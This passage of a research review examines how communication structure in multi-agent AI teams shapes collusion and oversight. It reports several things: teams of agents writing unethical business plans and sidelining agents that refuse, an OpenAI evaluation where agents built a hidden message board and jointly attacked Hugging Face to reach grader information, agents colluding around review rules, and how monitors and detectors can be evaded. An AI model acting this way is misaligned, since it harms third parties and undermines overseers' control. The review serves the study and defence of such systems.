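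For agents that must compete, adding sellers of different kinds may do more to prevent collusion than cutting message channels. Hiding prices would also make collusion harder, but customers need to see them. It is also better to act early, because collusion can outlast the reward that produced it (*Sticky Collusion*, 2026).

### Misconduct without a conspiracy

A team can break its rules even if no members conspire. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to advise a business whose goals conflicted with ethical conduct. One such business was a bank that wanted to earn more from loans, and its data showed that its most profitable customers were often poor households and minorities who paid late fees. The other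 two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. In one attempt at the bank task, a single agent refused to write the plan and proposed an alternative, which scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team wrote a plan that targeted low-income areas and recommended keeping documents to defend it against regulators. That plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

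Across the advice tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that attempted the task. A language model assigned these scores by comparing the proposals with Anthropic's published principles for its models. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

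To see whether the graph caused the problem, Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 advisory teams of 3 to 16 agents. The teams were hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random. They also differed in the agents' roles, how contacts were assigned and the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics. Hierarchical and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. The agents' prompts had a larger effect than the graph. A larger share of agents with ordinary prompts raised the ethics score and lowered the business score.

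The transcripts suggest why the shape of the graph made little difference. Every team divided the work, so a star and a flat team could both miss a concern that was outside every agent's part. Agents with broad roles sometimes raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually contributed without considering the whole plan. An agent working alone had to think about the entire request, and it always discussed the ethics.

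Teams also worked around agents that refused to take part. The others stopped emailing them and passed their contributions to more willing colleagues, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to hear the objections. This could happen without planning, as long as each agent kept writing to the colleagues whose replies helped it finish the job.

Reviewers provided little protection in the software tasks. In one attempt at the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation because false stories attracted more views. It asked a colleague that had written a more balanced program to approve the strategy, and the colleague did so without mentioning the conflict.

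The gap between teams and single agents depended strongly on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage on a 0-to-1 ethics scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the advice tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. With GPT-4.1, there was no consistent gap, and single agents also scored poorly on ethics. Changing the model therefore had a much larger effect than changing the graph, although it did not narrow the gap in every task.

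Anthropic found a similarly weak effect of formal structure when it asked teams of agents to build a computer game. Some teams had no assigned structure, some had prescribed roles, and some had a "CEO" that gave out the work. The games were poor in every case. All the agents could use the same forum and code repository, so the CEO prompt changed who was supposed to give orders but did not limit which agents could communicate with each other.

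### A coordinator that the workers cannot see

In these teams, agents knew which colleagues they were dealing with. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested what happens when they do not. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. The hidden coordinator edited and redistributed the team's messages at set times, and the workers saw the result as an automatic notice of a change in team policy. The workers' messages gave no sign that they had noticed the coordinator.

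The agents first role-played residents of a house whose automated manager made increasingly abusive demands and finally ordered them to choose someone to send out into the cold. They could speak publicly or write a private monologue. Fukui combined the share of private monologue with counts of certain words into a "dissociation index". When the prompt included detailed ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 for teams with a hidden coordinator, −0.34 for teams with a visible leader and −0.08 for teams without a leader.

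The index, whose name suggests a psychological condition, adds the standardised share of private monologue to the standardised number of "protective" words, then subtracts the standardised number of sexual words. A second measure, the "collective pathology index", reverses the signs of the two word counts, so the average of the two indices is just the standardised share of private monologue. Both indices were higher with a hidden coordinator than with a visible leader, so the clearest finding is that teams with a hidden coordinator wrote more in private. The table shows the share of actions that were private monologue.

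| Team | Leader or coordinator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | None | 6.1% |

The hidden coordinator had little reason to speak in public, because its prompt told it that the other members did not know it existed and could not see its statements directly. If all the agents took the same number of actions, the coordinator alone accounts for about half of the difference in private monologue between teams with a hidden coordinator and teams with a visible leader.

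The increase among the workers is more interesting because they did not know that the coordinator existed, but secrecy may not be the cause either. The workers received unexplained policy notices while an automated system was threatening them, and they may have thought the notices were further orders from that system. The leaderless teams received no such notices, and the visible leaders signed their summaries. Sending the same notices from a simple program would show whether a hidden agent makes a difference.

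None of this shows that a hidden coordinator causes misconduct. In a second task, the teams reviewed a software design with three planted faults, and every team found at least one, whatever its structure. But this test could hardly have revealed a difference between structures, because the scoring program searched for keywords and also registered at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a design without planted faults. The experiment does show that agents can work under a coordinator without noticing it, so asking the workers how their team is organised would not reliably reveal one.

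### Why structure mattered in some experiments and not in others

The graph can affect misconduct only if the misconduct depends on which agents can communicate. Two agents dividing jobs between themselves need to exchange information, so a private channel may help them. If the whole team adopts a harmful goal from its instructions, no agent has to persuade another, and changing the graph affects how efficiently the team pursues the goal more than whether it pursues it. This helps explain why the agents' instructions mattered more than the graph in the 90 advisory teams.

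Agents that lack a direct channel can also communicate by another route. The pricing agents could read the listings, the leaderless misinformation group shared its lessons, and the game-building agents all used one forum. In each case, a diagram of who could send direct messages would have left out a connection that the agents used. If an experiment compares a star with a complete graph, a shared route like these may make the star a complete graph in practice.

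Control over the outcome also matters. The hospital's provisioner was powerful because it held the supplies, and in every advisory team one agent wrote the final proposal. Changing the graph around such agents may have little effect if they keep the same powers. But even a small change to the graph can matter a great deal if it also changes who makes a decision, as when a group of fraudsters loses its leader and each member starts to choose its own tactics.

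The weak average effect in the 90 teams could also hide stronger effects in particular cases. Suppose one of the seven agents building the online shop refuses to launch it because customers' payment details are exposed. In a complete graph, the other six can ignore it and still use the 15 channels among themselves. In a star, the planner can ignore a specialist that refuses, but if the planner refuses, the specialists cannot reach one another. In the tree, a middle manager that refuses cuts off its two subordinates. Averaging over every position a refusing agent might hold would understate the graph's importance for an agent at a bottleneck.

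A developer can make an agent's objection binding without changing which agents can message each other. If the software blocks the launch until the security specialist approves it, the other agents gain nothing by leaving the specialist out of their emails. The specialist must still be willing to refuse, and the reviewer in the news task was not.

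## Unplanned coordination observed in working systems

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided which agents could communicate. In a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, so the designed communication graph had no edges. However, about 1,200 agents came to share a message board inside a software package store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

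*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the group worked. OpenAI gave the three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning.

### How the edges formed

All the agents shared one copy of the package store, so one agent could leave text there for others to find. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. Often an agent would write a note for its own later use, and another agent that found it would infer that other agents were present. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to tasks where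 the tool was switched off.

In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store, and OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased their messages. Within about a day of the evaluations restarting, agents had started a new board. A second board followed five hours later and became the main one, with 1,188 messages from 53 agents in its first three hours. However, these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. A model without that experience might have taken longer to start a board, or might never have started one.

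The agents on the board were a biased sample. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer also joined more often.

These figures support a caution in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually open to messages that justified cheating. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

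### A hierarchy inside a complete graph

A board that everyone can read and write to is in effect a complete graph, connecting all 719,400 pairs of the 1,200 agents. The conversations were much sparser. About 63,000 of the items were messages rather than files, so even if each had linked a different pair, they would have covered less than 9 percent of the total.

At least 39 percent of the messages were replies that named a sender or recipient. As the board filled up, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and this time it spread. The mailboxes made messages easier to find, but they were not private. One agent looked inside another's mailbox and copied the design.

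About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget for work. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent, but the sample shows that counting only a coordinator's own messages can miss much of its influence.

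Groups of people in a complete graph often took a long time to organise themselves. These agents did so quickly, but their hierarchy was loose. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent on July 11, as other agents took charge of the attack. They could do this because messages didn't have to pass through the coordinator, whereas in a star they would have to pass through the hub.

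The agents also invented rules for working together. They named an owner for shared work, asked one another to pause, and allowed vetoes. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a proposal before going ahead, and another complained that its requests to pause had no effect.

Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had posted the keys needed to check these signatures by the end of July 13, but signed messages made up less than 1 percent of the total. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

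### Why agents joined and what they got wrong

After an agent first found a way into Hugging Face's systems, the news spread quickly. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the program that would grade them, or access to it, 25 as citing an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

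Most agents, then, probably did not need an order. They learned from the board about an opportunity that served an aim they already had. This resembles simple contagion, since one post could be enough, but an agent reading the board also saw how many others had joined. One agent reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that had paused because its task did not authorise its next action. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although neither had authority over the other.

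Agents could also use the same channel to restrain each other. One agent asked the board whether it could email a stranger to request access to data. Another vetoed the idea, and the first complied. Some agents refused to join the attack. In the advisory teams described earlier, colleagues stopped including agents that refused in their emails. On an open board, agents didn't need to exclude those that refused, because others could pick up the work.

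An error cascade also contributed to the attack. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, but they believed that the grading program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check for this. The agents had taken the idea from the benchmark's published paper and repeated it on the board, and the agent that started the board passed it to the main coordinator. Agents could also read the paper themselves, so the board was not the only source of the mistake.

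Other false claims did not last as long. When their virtual computers began restarting without warning, some agents blamed a lack of memory. They gave up this explanation after others reported restarts despite having enough memory. Agents could observe the restarts directly, but the grading program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer investigate. Similarly, the outer members of Leavitt's star usually could not recognise the hub's mistake from their own cards. Extra channels help a group correct an error only if some member has evidence against it.

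Some agents also risked ending their own attempts by running experiments to give the others information, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on this work. This cooperation looks very different from the frequent defection in prisoner's dilemma experiments. But many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose, and some agreed only after other agents pressured them. About 95 percent of the attackers also ran on the same model, and this similarity may have encouraged cooperation. The incident does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

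### Would another graph have changed the outcome?

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect that an outside process stopped the agents. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

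The loss of its hubs is only one possible explanation for the group's collapse. Many ordinary agents disappeared along with the coordinators, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had not produced the information about grading it was meant to obtain. Testing whether the group depended on its hubs would require stopping only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of ordinary agents in others.

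There is better evidence that having a board mattered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some experiments required a channel between agents, because one agent had to give up its attempt and others had to read the result. But this compares some communication with none, so it provides little evidence about whether a star would have been safer than a board. A star's hub might have held back the news of the first success or spread it just as fast.

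Secrecy probably had little to do with the agents' choice of an open board, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. Their choice therefore does not show that an open board was the best structure for secrecy, although the economic model of covert networks does favour a complete graph when detecting one member is unlikely to expose the others.

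The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, and its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. A separate security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board, but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In later tests, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The same missing edges in the design may therefore carry very different risks, depending on the agents' instructions and how they are monitored.

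Wijk and colleagues also had limited access. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, the two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public material from the published account. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the main model or access the company's data directly. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and selected most of them by searching for traces of the board, which largely leaves out agents that never found it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 on the board would be 6 percent of the total.

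The evidence about who wrote each message is strong. The investigators sampled 100 messages at random and identified the likely writer of 99 among their transcripts. Their account of why agents acted is less certain, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

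The board was only part of the actual graph. Agents also passed information through other parts of the package store and through outside services. When OpenAI responded on July 20, it disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages.

The incident adds to the experimental findings by showing that agents can create edges themselves. Leaving out every message tool does not necessarily isolate the agents, because any store they can all write to and read from gives every pair a possible channel, whatever communication graph the builder designed. Giving each agent its own storage would close that channel, but any other shared service could open another.

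### Messages left for later agents

In a second case, agents coordinated without running at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

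AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from isolation to communicate. An agent that can post on public sites can use the internet as a very large shared board. The agents that exchanged answers on a German wiki had found a smaller one. A public post also creates an edge to agents that run later, which a diagram of the agents running at any one moment would omit. Stopping the agent that wrote the post does not remove this edge, because the post can stay up. The same happened at OpenAI, where agents running on another model later used material that the first group had left in the package store.

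AISI's case is weaker evidence about how common this is. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Some prompts misled the agent into believing it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Many ExploitGym agents were in a similar position, since their tasks were impossible. Being stuck may encourage agents to seek help from one another, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because in some runs the AISI agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed.

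### Reply networks on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site designed for AI agents to talk to one another. Any agent can comment on another's post, so the designed communication graph is close to complete. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) mapped who replied to whom during the site's first three and a half days. The reply network contained 5,981 agents and 70,145 one-way links, 0.2 percent of the possible number.

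Links were also spread very unevenly among agents. The average agent replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to only one, because a few agents replied to a great many. Busy agents mostly interacted with less active ones, forming a hub-and-spoke network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. So even when agents can contact anyone, their network can be closer to a set of stars than a complete graph.

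Few of these contacts became conversations. Only 20 percent of the links ran in both directions, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some human social networks, and 93.5 percent of comments received no reply. The agents on OpenAI's board had a stronger reason to answer one another because they shared a problem and one agent's discovery could help many others. That may explain why they divided up work while Moltbook's agents rarely replied to each other, although the two groups also differed in their models, software and instructions.

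Agents on Moltbook were an average of 2.91 steps apart, where each step links two agents that exchanged at least one comment. Such short paths might let an error spread quickly, but they don't show that any claim travelled the whole way. The network also omits agents that read a post without replying, so it could understate how many agents a popular false claim reached.

Copying is hard to interpret as well. Holtz found that 34 percent of messages were exact duplicates, and that seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, accounted for 16 percent of all messages. Agents may have picked up these texts from one another, or a few accounts may have posted them repeatedly on their owners' instructions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what each agent had read before it posted and what its owner had told it to do.

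## Tests of where and how to monitor an agent network

An overseer who wants to catch such groups early must decide which messages to read. Suppose the overseer of the online shop's seven agents can read only six channels. That covers every channel in a star, chain or tree, 86 percent of those in a ring and 29 percent of those in a complete graph. The gap widens as teams grow. With twenty agents, reading 19 channels covers a whole star but only 10 percent of a complete graph.

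The overseer could instead choose agents and read everything they send and receive. The table shows how many agents it would have to choose to see every channel.

| Graph of seven agents | Share covered by reading six channels | Agents whose traffic covers every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 100% | 1 (the planner) |
| Two-level binary tree | 100% | 2 (the middle managers) |
| Chain | 100% | 3 |
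| Ring | 86% | 4 |
| Complete | 29% | 6 |

In the complete graph, leaving out any two agents leaves the channel between them unread.

The star is easy to monitor only if its agents have no other channels. If two specialists exchange notes through a hidden file, the overseer reads six of the seven actual channels but misses the file, which is the channel that matters for detecting covert coordination. If all the specialists can write to a common folder, the actual graph is complete and the overseer again reads only 29 percent of the channels.

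Monitoring also depends on who supplies the record. A planner that summarises its own traffic for the overseer is a single point of failure, because it can leave out its own mistakes or a deal with a specialist. One remedy from the economic models is to pay such a supervisor for honest reports, but if the software writes a log that the agents can't edit, the overseer doesn't need to rely on the planner.

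### Hubs, samples, boards and actions

Watching only the busiest agent takes little effort, but it misses a lot in a dense graph. The main coordinator on OpenAI's accidental message board sent only about 10 percent of the assignments posted while it was active.

Sampling channels at random works better against collusion that continues for some time than against a single exchange, which it would usually miss. Suppose two agents in the complete graph use their direct channel in every round. An overseer who always reads the same six channels has a 29 percent chance of reading theirs, and no chance if the agents know which six it reads. An overseer who draws six new channels each round has an 81 percent chance of reading the colluders' channel at least once in five rounds. If the overseer recognises the collusion only half the times it reads that channel, its chance of detecting the collusion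 within five rounds is 54 percent.

Dense graphs are usually hard to monitor, but a shared board is an exception because one log contains every post. The remaining difficulties are the volume of posts and judging how to respond to them. OpenAI's agents posted about ten messages and files a minute, and responders who had seen their earlier messages let the evaluation continue. The log also has to record which process wrote each post, since those agents could post under any name.

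Checking agents' actions doesn't require finding the channel they communicate through, and it could reveal sellers that match prices without exchanging messages. But some agents plan to collude and then fail, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend examining messages as well.

Judging each agent's record separately can still miss what the agents do together. One specialist might switch off the payment log for maintenance while another exports customer data to test a backup. Each action has a reasonable explanation, and only the combination leaves an unrecorded copy of the data.

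Looking for groups is harder than looking for individuals because there are more possible groups. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition. Without that knowledge, an auditor of seven agents would have to test 119 possible coalitions of two to six agents. If each test had a 5 percent false alarm rate, an honest team would set off about six false alarms on average. A team of twenty has more than a million possible coalitions, so an auditor would need some other clue, such as a record of who wrote to whom, to choose which ones to test.

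### Finding the agent that does not fit

Some detectors use the communication graph to pick out suspicious agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe one that needs no examples of attacks:

1. A language model converts each agent's latest answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The detector combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. A small neural network turns the three into one description of the agent.
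3. During training, the software takes records of normal teams and adds random noise to some agents' numbers. The network learns to give normal agents similar descriptions and the altered ones different descriptions.
4. In use, the detector measures how similar each agent's description is to everyone else's. It flags the three least similar agents and stops their messages from reaching the others.

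The researchers tested teams with three attackers, and the table averages the results over six combinations of attack and question set. The middle columns give the share of agents whose output was wrong or malicious after three rounds. The last column gives the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent, where guessing would score 50 percent.

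| Graph | No defence | BlindGuard | Attacker ranked above honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.2% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Tree | 26.6% | 13.4% | 75.6% |
| Star | 33.1% | 13.5% | 83.6% |
| Random | 31.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% |

The star was the most vulnerable graph without a defence, but detection also worked best there. With BlindGuard on, the differences between graphs almost disappeared. G-Safeguard, an older detector that learns from labelled attacks, did better still, leaving 8.8 to 10.8 percent of agents wrong. But when the researchers trained both detectors on one kind of attack and tested them on another, G-Safeguard ranked attackers correctly only 60 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 79 percent for BlindGuard.

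In one test of the star network, the attacker was an outer agent, but the detector wrongly flagged the honest hub. Cutting off the hub's messages still stopped the wrong answer from spreading, because the outer agents could reach one another only through the hub. This did little harm in a quiz, where every agent can answer alone, but in the online shop, silencing an honest planner would stop the specialists from coordinating.

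The method also assumes that attackers are a minority. Suppose two agents on the same side have a similarity of 0.9 and two on opposite sides have 0.2. With one attacker among seven agents, the attacker's average similarity to the others is 0.20 and an honest agent's is 0.78. With three attackers that agree with one another, the gap narrows to 0.43 for an attacker and 0.55 for an honest agent. With four, the honest agents become the outliers. No agent stands out if the whole team drifts together, as the advisory teams did when they adopted a client's harmful goal.

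Miao and colleagues tested collusion by having one attacker write something irrelevant to distract the detector from the others. In the star network, 17.3 percent of agents were wrong after three rounds, compared with 35.7 percent without a defence. This was a fairly easy test because the detector could flag three agents and there were exactly three attackers, so flagging the decoy still left enough flags for the other two. In a separate test without a decoy, limiting the detector to two flags raised the share of wrong agents in the star from 20.3 to 27.3 percent. The detector also missed attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible objections, and it flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style.

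### Tracing an error back to its source

An honest agent that has accepted an error can keep spreading it after the attacker has gone. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for such "infected" agents as well as attackers. After each round, its detector examines an agent's current message, how it has changed since the last round and the average of the agent's messages so far. It then separately estimates how likely the agent is to be an attacker and to be infected.

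The software checks these estimates against the graph, since an infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour. If an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbour, is more than two steps from any known attacker and is not becoming more suspicious, the software treats the detection as a false alarm. Otherwise, it also flags the most suspicious neighbour. The software replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent that looks honest, and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies.

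On random graphs with GPT-4o-mini agents, Zhou and colleagues' method reduced the share of wrong or malicious agents from 38.3 to 6.1 percent when the attack planted false memories, and from 67.5 to 2.1 percent when it misused tools. G-Safeguard reduced the shares to 18.0 and 13.1 percent. For chains, trees and stars, Zhou and colleagues report only averages across the three graphs, on which their method also did better than the alternatives. These averages show that the method works beyond random graphs, but not which graph makes attackers easiest to find.

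The neighbour rule narrows down the suspects more on some graphs than on others. If a specialist in a star is infected, the only suspect is the planner, while an infected agent in the middle of a chain leaves two suspects. In a complete graph, everyone is a neighbour, so the rule excludes nobody. The rule can also mislead if the overseer has the wrong graph. An agent that picked up an error through a side channel may have no infected neighbour on the overseer's graph, so the software would either dismiss the infection or accuse an innocent agent.

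Replacing an attacker with a copy of another agent suits teams whose members all do the same job. In the online shop, this replacement could put a second documentation specialist in charge of payments. The detector also needs labelled training examples and at least one round of messages before it can act.

### Agents that hide what they are doing

The attackers in those tests mostly pushed wrong answers or harmful actions. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied saboteurs that tried to look cooperative. One agent in each team argued for an inferior but defensible solution, moved the discussion to a different problem, presented invented claims as accepted facts, or wasted time. The teams had a coordinator (centralised), discussed as equals and voted (decentralised), or passed work down through levels (layered).

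The decentralised teams lost the most accuracy on a programming test. Their accuracy fell from 84 to 55 percent when the saboteur invented facts and to 51 percent when it changed the problem. With the same two tactics, the layered teams' accuracy fell from 76 to 66 and 62 percent. On school mathematics problems, however, changing the problem reduced layered teams' accuracy from 94 to 69 percent, and decentralised teams' accuracy only from 96 to 89. These results do not support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that layered teams were highly robust. Averaged over all four tactics and six sets of tasks, centralised teams lost 6.3 points, layered teams 8.3 and decentralised teams 10.1.

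The average result for centralised teams may hide a small number of very bad outcomes. The experimenters expect a team to be highly vulnerable when the saboteur is its coordinator, but they placed the saboteur at random and did not report those runs separately.

AgentXposed looks for saboteurs by having a language model rate each agent's personality, including its apparent honesty, from its messages. It checks these ratings for changes and then questions the agents, using techniques borrowed from police interrogation. Among agents that argued for inferior solutions, it found 78 percent in layered teams, 75 percent in centralised teams and 74 percent in decentralised teams. Among agents that wasted time, it found 64, 60 and 56 percent, in the same order.

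Layered teams do slightly better, perhaps because narrow roles make odd behaviour easier to notice. But the percentages are consistent with about 80 saboteurs in each condition. If so, the largest gap is only six agents and could be due to chance. AgentXposed also did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tried it on openly wrong answers to common-sense questions. Removing the agents it flagged reduced the share of agents that were wrong only from 59.3 to 49.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 79.3 to 78.0 percent with a Qwen model.

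A much simpler monitor that counts tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) might catch the time-wasters. On general knowledge questions, they increased token use by 33 percent in centralised teams, 53 percent in layered teams and 68 percent in decentralised ones. An overseer that knows how many tokens a task normally takes could investigate teams that use far more, though a difficult task might also raise token use.

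Removing a suspected agent recovered about 10 points of accuracy in several settings with knowledge and arithmetic questions, but it made every type of team perform worse on the programming test. Reminding the suspect of its proper role raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points, possibly because the team kept a useful member.

### Using the graph to interpret a failure

Knowing the graph also helps a monitor look for likely failures. Liu and colleagues found that layered teams tended to lose information between stages, while centralised teams tended to fail at checking, as the hub's standards drifted from what the workers were doing. Agents working as equals confused their roles. Teams with a shared message pool gradually changed the meaning of earlier instructions.

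They then asked language models to identify which of 14 types of failure had occurred in transcripts. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare failures as much weight as common ones. Giving a small model the graph type and its typical failures raised its score from 0.173 to 0.350. A larger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already infer the structure from the transcript.

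The small model's gain may depend less on understanding the graph than it appears, because the prompt also gave the rate of each failure in earlier transcripts with the same graph. In the main collection, each graph type came from a single software framework, so these rates also reflected how often teams built with that framework failed in each way. On a separate collection, where the researchers planted faults in other teams, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the larger one from 0.320 to 0.356.

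An overseer may also have to work out the graph from the transcript. Liu and colleagues' software identified the declared graph type in 93.8 percent of the main transcripts and 76.5 percent of a second set, in which every graph used the same framework. In that second set, it identified a shared message pool only 56.9 percent of the time. This weakness is worrying because the agents in the OpenAI incident created this kind of connection.

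### Reading the private channel and checking the facts

Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures against the coalitions in their experiments. In one test, two agents instructed to collude shared a private channel while dividing up jobs. A monitor running on the same model as the agents read the private messages. When it found that the two had agreed who would take or avoid particular jobs, it posted a report on the team's public board.

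Over 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 without the monitor to 0.42 with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the audit probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also combined detection with publicity, so it does not show whether the coalition would have done as badly if the monitor had reported only to a human.

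The monitor's instructions were to flag any private agreement about jobs, whether or not it would harm the rest of the team, so two agents that were only trying to avoid duplicate work would also set it off. That may be acceptable if a report merely makes the agreement public, but such a report would be a poor basis for removing agents. The overseer also needs access to the private channel, which it would not have if the agents had created the channel themselves.

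The other countermeasure works without access to the adversaries' messages. In the scheduling task, the experimenters gave every agent an unchangeable record of when the supposedly absent teammate was really available. The number of cases in which agents believed the lie fell from 8 out of 40 to none. The adversaries sent about as many false messages as before, so the record worked by making agents more resistant to them.

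This protection should hold on any graph, because a claim's route doesn't matter if the recipient can check the claim. But the recipient needs a trustworthy record to check against, and many claims have none. The online shop's agents could check whether a test had passed, but not whether a proposed design would be easy to maintain.

### Stopping collusion that has already formed

Once a monitor finds collusion, the overseer has to decide what to change. *Sticky Collusion* tests several options on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. Each agent checked a piece of code and sent its partner a summary. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log had at least 2,000 characters and messages were limited to 200. An honest agent therefore had to reject everything, even though accepting usually earned a 10-point reward because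 the work was usually correct.

The experiment counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted anyway. Once a pair had colluded twice, the experiment saved the pair's history, then restarted copies from that point with one thing changed. It used 15 histories from each of three models.

| Change | Measure | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rounds with collusion | 83% | 100% | 100% |
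| Reward stops, agents told | Rounds with collusion | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting, with an audit message | Rounds with collusion | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | Remaining agent's acceptance rate | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | Rounds with collusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Complete logs allowed | Faulty work accepted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

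Removing the reward did not stop the collusion, because the agents still had a record of accepting summaries and of their reasons for doing so. When only part of that record was deleted, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when its past messages were deleted.

When there was no reward, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance because the newcomer always followed the rule. When the reward stayed in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer and the remaining agent ran on different models. Collusion formed much less often between two new agents, in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 with Gemini.

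The most effective repair was to let agents send complete logs. The agents then read the logs and rejected nearly all of the faulty work that the experimenters had planted. They had apparently taken a shortcut around a rule they could not follow, rather than developed a general habit of approving bad work. The result is therefore less alarming than the word "collusion" suggests, and it may not apply to agents that collude for a gain they would still want after the repair.

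The experiment had only two agents, so it could not compare graphs. In a star, a planner that keeps its memory would have the remaining agent's role with each of the six specialists, so replacing the specialists one by one might achieve little.

### Do more channels mean more honest witnesses?

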